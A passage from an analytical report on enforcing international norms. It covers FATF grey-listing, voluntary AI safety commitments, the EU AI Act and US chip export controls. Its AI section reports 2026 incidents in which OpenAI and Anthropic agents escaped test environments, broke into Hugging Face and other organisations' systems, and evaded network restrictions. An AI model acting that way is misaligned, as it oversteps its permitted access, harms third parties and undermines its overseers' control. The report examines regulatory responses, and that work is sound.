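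Panels still have some effect, because a ruling can give the two sides a starting point for talks even when neither can enforce it. In April 2026 the two sides in another dispute asked for more time to negotiate before the members considered the panel's report, and the United States supported the request.

### The FATF's lists

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, together with the European Commission and eight other countries. Under its 40 recommendations, governments should make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and find out who really owns companies. The recommendations are not a treaty, but FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in its network, most of them through regional bodies.

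The FATF checks compliance through peer evaluations, in which officials from other countries study a government's laws, then visit to see whether the police, courts and banks apply them. A country with serious weaknesses normally has about a year to correct them before the FATF considers listing it. The current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and puts more weight on whether the laws work in practice. The FATF adopted its reports on Canada and Türkiye from this round in June 2026.

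The FATF publishes two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to carry out an agreed plan under closer monitoring. Countries on the "black list", such as Iran and North Korea, have serious weaknesses and are not cooperating adequately, so the FATF asks other governments to take precautions or countermeasures against them. The grey list changes often. Interfax's *FATF leaves Russia's status unchanged* (2025) reports that it fell to 20 jurisdictions in October 2025, when South Africa, Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso left. In June 2026 Algeria and Namibia left after inspection visits, while FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

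### Why banks act on a listing

The grey list does not forbid any transactions. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) attributes its effect to the banks that connect a country to the international payment system. Suppose a large European bank earns $200,000 a year from handling payments for a bank in a small country and spends $150,000 a year checking them. After the country is listed, the European bank's compliance staff ask for more documents, and the checks cost $250,000 a year. The bank now loses $50,000 a year on the relationship, so it ends it. Investors may also use the list as a quick guide to risk and move their money elsewhere.

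This largely removes the sanctioners' dilemma, because the bank in the example saves money by withdrawing. It does not need to care about money laundering in the listed country or wait for other banks to act.

The banks are cautious because national laws bind them, even though the FATF's standards are voluntary for governments. In 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion, partly because Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through it. The European Union bases its own list of high-risk countries largely on the FATF's lists, and European banks must examine payments involving those countries more closely.

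### How much money a listing costs

Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, that foreign capital flowing into a country falls by 7.6% of GDP when the FATF grey-lists it (95% confidence interval about 4.6% to 10.5%). Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3% of GDP.

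The percentages refer to quarterly GDP. A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion produces $25 billion in a quarter, so the estimate implies a loss of $1.9 billion per quarter around the time of the listing.

The main difficulty was to separate the listing from everything else that moves capital, such as American interest rates or a falling credit rating. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, counting combinations, and too few listings to include them all. They used a method called lasso, which chooses the coefficients β that minimise

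(1/*n*) Σ(*y* − *xβ*)² + λ Σ|β|.

Here *y* is the capital inflow, *x* is the control variables and *n* is the number of observations. The first term measures how badly the model fits the data. The second penalizes large coefficients, and a higher λ sets more of them to zero, which removes those variables from the model.

Kida and Paetzold ran lasso twice, first to find the variables that predict inflows and then to find those that predict a listing. They then used an ordinary regression to estimate the effect of the listing while holding both sets of variables constant. Without the second lasso, they might have dropped a variable that predicts inflows only weakly but predicts listings well, and the estimate would have included that variable's effect. The final sample covered 81 countries between 2000 and 2017, of which 28 had been grey-listed.

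The estimated loss depends on how long a period counts as the time of listing. It is 4.8% with one quarter on either side of the announcement and 8.2% with four. Listings make up only about 0.7% of the observations, so a few unusual countries could have a large influence on the result. Residents also sent less money abroad at the time of listing, by around 3% of GDP in a simpler comparison, which offset part of the loss. The FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, so investors may have been reacting to the weakness as well as to the list.

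Lagarda and Verastegui found a smaller loss of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million in the example. A lower figure is expected because they tried to isolate the additional effect of the formal listing after banks had reacted to the evaluation. Earlier studies are mixed. One found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer international payments, while another found no systematic effect on tax havens. Overall, the evidence supports the view that listing has an economic cost, but the size of that cost is uncertain.

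Governments often behave as if the cost of grey-listing is high. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and carried out a long reform plan to get off it. During that time its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. India and the United States blame him for the 2008 Mumbai attacks, but Pakistan had left him largely free for years, so the listing probably contributed to his conviction. It is less certain that such reforms reduce money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui did not measure this, and they cite research arguing that listings can trap poorer countries in superficial compliance.

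### Russia since 2022

The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It condemned the war and raised concerns about Russia's arms trade with sanctioned countries. Suspension excludes a member from the FATF's decisions but does not put it on the grey or black list, so banks received only a general warning to watch for attempts to evade sanctions on Russia. The FATF repeated that warning in June 2023, when it also put Croatia, an EU member, on the grey list (ICBA, *Task force updates AML deficiency jurisdiction list*, 2023).

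In October 2024 China, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and other countries rejected Ukraine's proposal that the FATF blacklist Russia, according to a Reuters report cited by AML Intelligence. One source said the FATF had postponed the matter to gather more evidence. The FATF decides by consensus, so a few members can prevent a listing. South Africa was on the grey list when it rejected the proposal. In February 2026 the FATF confirmed that Russia's suspension still stood and did not mention a listing (FATF, 2026).

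The countries that rejected the proposal may have had reasons other than Russia's power. The lists are meant for countries with weak financial controls, and Russia had done fairly well in its 2019 evaluation. A government could oppose the war and still think that blacklisting Russia would politicize a technical process. But these countries also trade heavily with Russia or value its friendship, and we cannot tell from their votes which reason mattered more.

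Western governments cut Russia off from much of the financial system without the FATF. They froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and removed several large banks from SWIFT, the main network for payment messages. They could do this because the reserves were in their currencies and the network was subject to European law. The sanctions did not stop the war, and Russia moved much of its trade to countries that had not joined them.

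### Legal form and market access

Comparing the WTO directly with the FATF would make binding law look weaker than it is, because the WTO's hardest recent cases involve the United States, while the FATF lists mostly small and middle-sized economies. Comparisons within each system are fairer. Antigua had the same legal right to retaliate against the United States as Canada and Mexico, but it bought too few American goods for retaliation to get Congress's attention. Croatia and Russia were subject to the same non-binding FATF recommendations, but only Russia had allies that would block a listing. In both systems, outcomes varied while the legal form stayed the same, and access to a market that the violator needed explains much of the variation.

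Legal form still had some effect in the labelling case. The arbitrators set a sum and authorized retaliation, so the United States had no legal ground to respond with its own tariffs. The disputes over metal tariffs lacked this final ruling, so both sides could claim to be enforcing the rules.

Enforcement through banks is also imprecise and hard to reverse. A government can withdraw a tariff on the day the violator complies, but a bank that has closed an account has to pay to reopen it. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40–70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the grey list. Honest businesses bear much of the cost in the meantime.

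Market access may help explain why, in the synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues, only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. The European Union also uses market access as leverage over AI companies that want to sell there. This leverage weakens as the target's own market grows. If the European bank in the earlier example earned $20 million a year from a large country, an extra $100,000 of checks would not make it leave. Governments would have to order it out, as they did with Russia, and would again have to decide whether the punishment was worth the cost to themselves.

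## Rules for AI companies: voluntary commitments and the EU AI Act

Companies that build frontier AI have made public safety promises that no court can enforce. Those that sell their models in the European Union must also obey its AI Act, and if they break it they face large fines and could lose access to the market. Mostly the same companies are subject to both, so differences in enforcement probably come from the rules and from whoever applies them. Both kinds of norm were tested in the summer of 2026, when AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

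### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not reduce enough.

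The commitments do not create an organization to check compliance. Each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them, so outsiders can easily verify only whether the company has a framework.

Many signatories failed even that test. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, which left eight of the twenty signatories without one. Those eight suffered no penalty. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, promised a final version within three months, and published it in August, three months late. In July, while the framework was overdue, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The missed deadline evidently did not deter the department, though it had never undertaken to enforce the commitments and gave similar contracts to Anthropic,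 Google and OpenAI.

Google's case was more disputed. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, and did not publish one until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The British government had helped broker the commitments but had no legal power to penalise anyone for breaking them.

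In an independent review, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Few companies quantified the risk they would accept or named the capabilities that would make them pause development. The criteria are demanding, and the Seoul text does not require most of them, so a company could score low without breaking its promise. This suggests that the promise was easy to keep, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect of a norm that states or firms write for themselves.

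Earlier promises, which Joe Biden's White House obtained in 2023, also produced uneven results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on what they had disclosed publicly. The average score was a little over 50%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some of the eleven may have had good security that they didn't disclose, but without an inspector, outsiders couldn't tell.

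### When a company weakens its pledge

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development of a model that lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Critics can reply that a promise with this condition lapses in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

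In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its own safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

Both changes follow the logic of reciprocity in arms control, but the two companies had no treaty with their competitors and no agreed way to tell whether a rival had cheated. Neither change carried a penalty, because each company was rewriting its own policy. This also makes the response rate for voluntary norms hard to measure, because a company that expects to break a pledge can withdraw it first, leaving no breach to punish.

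### The G7 reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental research body of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework for it. Companies answer the same questionnaire about how they identify risks, test and secure their models, and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as firms that don't build frontier models.

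The OECD does not verify the answers. A common format makes companies easier to compare, and a false statement could embarrass a company later, perhaps in court. But a company loses nothing by staying silent, so the framework has the same weakness that Dai found in official reporting on human rights. It also lacks the treaty duty to report that exists for human rights.

### The White House Accord

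On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control that it describes:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack or gain unintended access to computer systems
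- a team inside the company that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports of both.

The Accord imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes. It does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

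A former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, examined the Accord's wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Agreements with CFIUS must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Government lawyers would strike out the Accord's main sentence because it states only what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do, so nobody could ever prove that a company had broken it. The Accord uses "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly and develop standards.

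Those meetings also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Competitors that jointly refused to deal with a reckless developer could face a similar claim, so antitrust law may discourage companies from enforcing the norm on one another.

The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by the later date. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will audit against. The dates still make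 a failure easier to see, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor much more easily than whether it takes safety seriously.

### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act regulates many uses of AI, but its rules for general-purpose models matter most for frontier developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act places stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

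A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 10 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²³ operations, which makes it general-purpose without systemic risk. With 200 billion parameters and the same text, the figure is 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the stricter duties apply.

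The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model it considers dangerous. This flexibility matters because developers keep getting more capability from the same compute.

Companies must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data for every general-purpose model. If a model has systemic risk, the company must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but according to EUbusiness, companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by that date in 2025.

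### The code of practice

Because the Act describes these duties in general terms, independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, on how companies can fulfil them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still subject to the Act, but it has to demonstrate compliance by other means and can expect more questions from the Commission.

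The safety chapter brings parts of the Seoul commitments closer to law. A signatory must have a safety framework, submit it to the Commission and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. So although Anthropic's own policy no longer includes its pledge to pause, the company is still party to a similar promise in Europe. The company still sets the criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can now question them.

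The chapter also gives deadlines for reporting incidents. For example, a company should send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

### The Commission's powers and their limits

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

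The percentage limit applies to the largest developers, because it exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, which it takes in about eleven days. If an unsafe shortcut brings a new model to market a month earlier, the fine might be worth paying even if it were certain. Withdrawal is harder to treat as a cost of business, because the company loses European sales until it complies.

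The AI Office has several sources of information besides the companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* mentions a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool, and a new scientific adviser who will support model testing. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that firms building products on someone else's model can also complain about that model's developer. These firms see how the model behaves in use, so they can notice problems before the office does, much as exporters notice a trade barrier before their governments do. However, they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

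The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, because EU governments kept control of those matters. It still covers a model on general sale that an army also buys. The exclusion leaves the uses with the highest security stakes outside the only binding regime with a standing inspectorate for frontier models. The Act's record therefore cannot show whether European governments would enforce limits on military AI.

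### The Commission's first steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One set went to developers of highly advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. Arab48 (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

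On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that developers should "get their house in order". He also mentioned recalling models, the strongest measure available, which the Commission had not previously raised in public over specific incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The AI Office had judged the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

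The Commission sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. It had announced no model evaluation, market restriction or fine.

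### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In June an OpenAI agent had also opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. Anthropic disclosed only at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, the earliest of them in April. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a testing partner had mistakenly given the models a real internet connection instead of a simulated one.

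Hugging Face could tell that it had been attacked but not by whom, so in Dai's terms it was only half able to monitor the breach. Only the developer had the records that linked the attack to its agents. Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but she also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She thinks companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. An honest company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, just as Chinese officials could not report the hidden CFC-11 plants. Fines for failing to report will not help a company detect these incidents.

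### Who responded, and how fast

| Who acted | Main powers | First known step after the July attack | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Control of its own training and releases | Containment from 20 July, then a training pause | Several pauses and a shelved release |
| Anthropic | Control of its own training and releases | Disclosure on 30 July, then a pause in riskier work | Several weeks of delay to that work |
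| European Commission | Information requests, evaluations, fines, market withdrawal | Information requests in late August | Replies under review |
| US Congress | Hearings and demands for documents | A senator's inquiry in September | No power to fine |
| White House | Political pressure | The Accord on 29 September | First voluntary deadlines set |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenas, lawsuits, binding orders | Subpoenas in mid-October | No penalty announced |
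| US state attorneys general | Lawsuits under consumer law | A suit by eight states in October | No penalty announced |

The companies acted first and gave up the most in the short term. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. After another agent got around network restrictions in September, OpenAI paused most work in which its most capable models used outside tools. It then shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic suspended its outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training for several weeks.

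No state or institution imposed these pauses, so they are not enforcement, but the prospect of enforcement may have encouraged them. The AI Office's powers began three weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and both companies could expect lawsuits. They also had reasons unrelated to punishment, since a developer that cannot control its agents may damage its own systems and lose customers. The timing does not show which of these motives led to the pauses. A company that pauses voluntarily can also resume whenever it likes.

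The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began looking at AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September but gave no details, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. In mid-October the agency subpoenaed both companies for documents about the incidents and their safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the requests covered marketing material and privacy policies.

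The FTC is relying on a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which lets it act without a new AI law. But it has to show that a company misled consumers or harmed them in a way they could not avoid, and that standard is hard to apply to a hacked business. For a first violation, the agency can usually obtain only an order to change the conduct, with fines if the company breaks it.

Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC's investigation also covers METR. METR develops no frontier models, and in August it had published one of the few independent accounts of what the agents did at Hugging Face. If outside testers come to expect subpoenas, they may write less down, and regulators would know less about the companies.

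Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September. The eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI a day before the FTC sent its subpoenas. They allege violations of consumer-protection law, so winning would not necessarily establish a rule about runaway agents.

### Whether the companies broke a rule

A slow response is evidence of weak enforcement only if there was a breach. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as planned trials of a system's intended use, so an accidental escape does not qualify as one.

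The argument for covering the incidents relies on Article 55. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. On this reading, the company breached the article by failing to foresee what its agents could do in a test, regardless of what they then did to Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources describe the Commission's possible case in similar terms. The reading has the advantage of giving the word "development" an effect that the exemption would otherwise cancel. But Article 55 concerns risks to the EU, which may explain why the Commission asked which incidents had affected European organisations. The companies might also object that the Commission had no enforcement powers in July, although the duties already applied.

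The rules were not written with AI agents in mind, and the European Commission describes its regulatory thinking about agents as "only preliminary". The Commission may therefore have spent months on its questions because the law was unclear, rather than because it was unwilling to act. Opening proceedings would be better evidence of its willingness to act than any letter it has sent so far.

The voluntary norms are even less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic could suffer these incidents without breaking the Seoul commitments, as long as they followed their own frameworks. The Accord addresses unintended access to computer systems, but it came eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

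### Home governments and foreign regulators

The US government has the most direct control over these companies, but it also has strong reasons to be lenient. The Indian Express describes the Trump administration's approach to AI as largely hands-off because it wants to win a race with China. Trump has said the Justice Department and other law-enforcement bodies will "rein things in if we have to". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also helps lead a federal task force whose purpose, as Crowell & Moring report, includes keeping America ahead in AI. When the FTC investigates an American AI company, he has to weigh penalties against the task force's goal of helping such companies succeed.

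Despite the mixed motives, American officials have taken some action. The FTC subpoenaed two of the country's leading AI developers within three months of the attack, and state officials, who are not responsible for the race with China, went to court. Enforcement power in the United States is divided among several bodies, which have their own reasons to act even when the White House prefers voluntary promises.

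Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the EU has less to lose by punishing them, and it can use access to its market as leverage. But their home governments could retaliate. After the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under a different technology law in December 2025, the United States imposed visa bans on several Europeans, including a former commissioner who had championed the law. Trump accuses the EU of using such laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal AI proceedings to increase the tension. In Thompson's terms, punishment has high political and material costs even though its direct target is a company.

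In the X case, the fine came two years after the Commission opened proceedings. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029, when the models involved in the 2026 incidents would probably be obsolete. The Commission also has the power to restrict a model's sale, which can work faster than a fine but would provoke a sharper reaction from Washington.

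## Export controls on AI chips and models

The United States can imprison someone for up to 20 years for deliberately exporting an advanced AI chip to China without a licence, whereas the European Union can fine companies that break its AI Act. American prosecutors have charged several groups of alleged smugglers, and the controls also apply to chip factories and data centres abroad. But punishing a smuggler may enforce one state's policy rather than an international norm, because no treaty restricts who may buy AI chips. The United States wrote the rules and decides on exceptions, and since 2025 it has twice let companies sell restricted chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

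### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) traces them to a rule of 7 October 2022 on advanced chips and the computers that contain them. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

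Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Exporting a chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more.

The 2022 rule also depended on how fast chips exchange data with one another, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip, and under this test the slower versions needed a licence too. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below another limit of 2,400. Exact thresholds are easy to apply, but manufacturers can also use them to work out what they can still sell.

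The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews some licence applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refuses them. The total processing performance (TPP) values below are calculated from the chip makers' published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | US policy on sales to China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Vetted buyers may receive a licence |
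| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses some. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added two more rules of this kind and restricted the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024).

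BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies, and anyone supplying them with controlled goods needs a licence. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) records that it added 140 names in December 2024. Listing a company does not always stop trade with it. Bloomberg News' *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reports that, over about six months ending in April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 301 licences worth almost $103 billion for two listed Chinese companies, the telecoms firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

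The Netherlands and Japan make much of the machinery that chip factories need, and in 2023 both introduced their own export controls on it after talks with the United States. Exporting states usually agree on such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it works by consensus and Russia is a member, so the three governments coordinated outside it. This coordination is the closest thing to a shared norm in the export control system, though it covers machines rather than AI chips or models. American pressure also supports it. BIS exempted both countries from its December 2024 rules on foreign-made equipment, which gave them a reason to keep their own controls.

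### The enforcement record

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is a small agency. In 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million, fewer than 600 staff and a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, which many chips bound for China pass through.

One of the largest BIS penalties went to Seagate, which agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of hard drives. That is roughly a quarter of the sales, so it might not cancel the profit. BIS was harsher in February 2026, when Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, around twice the value of the chip-making equipment it had shipped to SMIC. That penalty came about four years after the shipments, which were made in 2021 and 2022. A 2023 congressional report accused BIS of putting American companies' business first and being reluctant to penalise violators, according to Bloomberg News'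 *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* (2023).

Smugglers face criminal charges. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting servers to China. The prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in the scheme.

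Nobody knows how many smugglers are never caught. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At around $25,000 a chip, the $160 million case involved about 6,400 chips, less than 5% of the central estimate. If prosecutors prove the Super Micro case, that share would rise considerably.

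The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical traces of banned Blackwell chips in the published weights of leading Chinese models. If the method is sound, outsiders can learn what hardware a developer used without inspecting its facilities, but not whether the developer smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on AI chips. A trusted server would send the chip a signed message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, places the chip no more than 1,000 km away. Nvidia has opposed a mandate but said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to check location. A location check could reveal that a chip registered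 in Malaysia was in China, but not that a Chinese company was using a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips began renting time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented capacity to supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. It expected smuggling to account for only 7% by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

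A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this practice. Exporters need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will give companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). BIS will presume that an exporter knows of a violation if the data centre does not provide enough information about its customers. Private firms that risk penalties themselves therefore do much of the monitoring, as banks do under the FATF's standards.

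The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Commerce may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A court might not uphold all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, and that it had asked Congress for a law to cover remote access, which Congress has not passed. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited many of these arrangements. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that this will surprise companies that thought they had found a legal alternative. BIS's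 current interpretation also complicates any estimate of how often it punishes known breaches, because if that interpretation is right, BIS ignored a very large number of them for three years.

A scandal may have prompted the new rule. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned days before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. Singh notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has faced criticism because his department had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

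### Chip sales to China in return for money

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 chip to China, and in July it reversed the decision. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican head of a House panel on China, objected that the H20 was far better than anything China could mass-produce. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications.

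On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. On the same day, the Justice Department announced a $160 million smuggling case against defendants who had been moving chips that included the H200.

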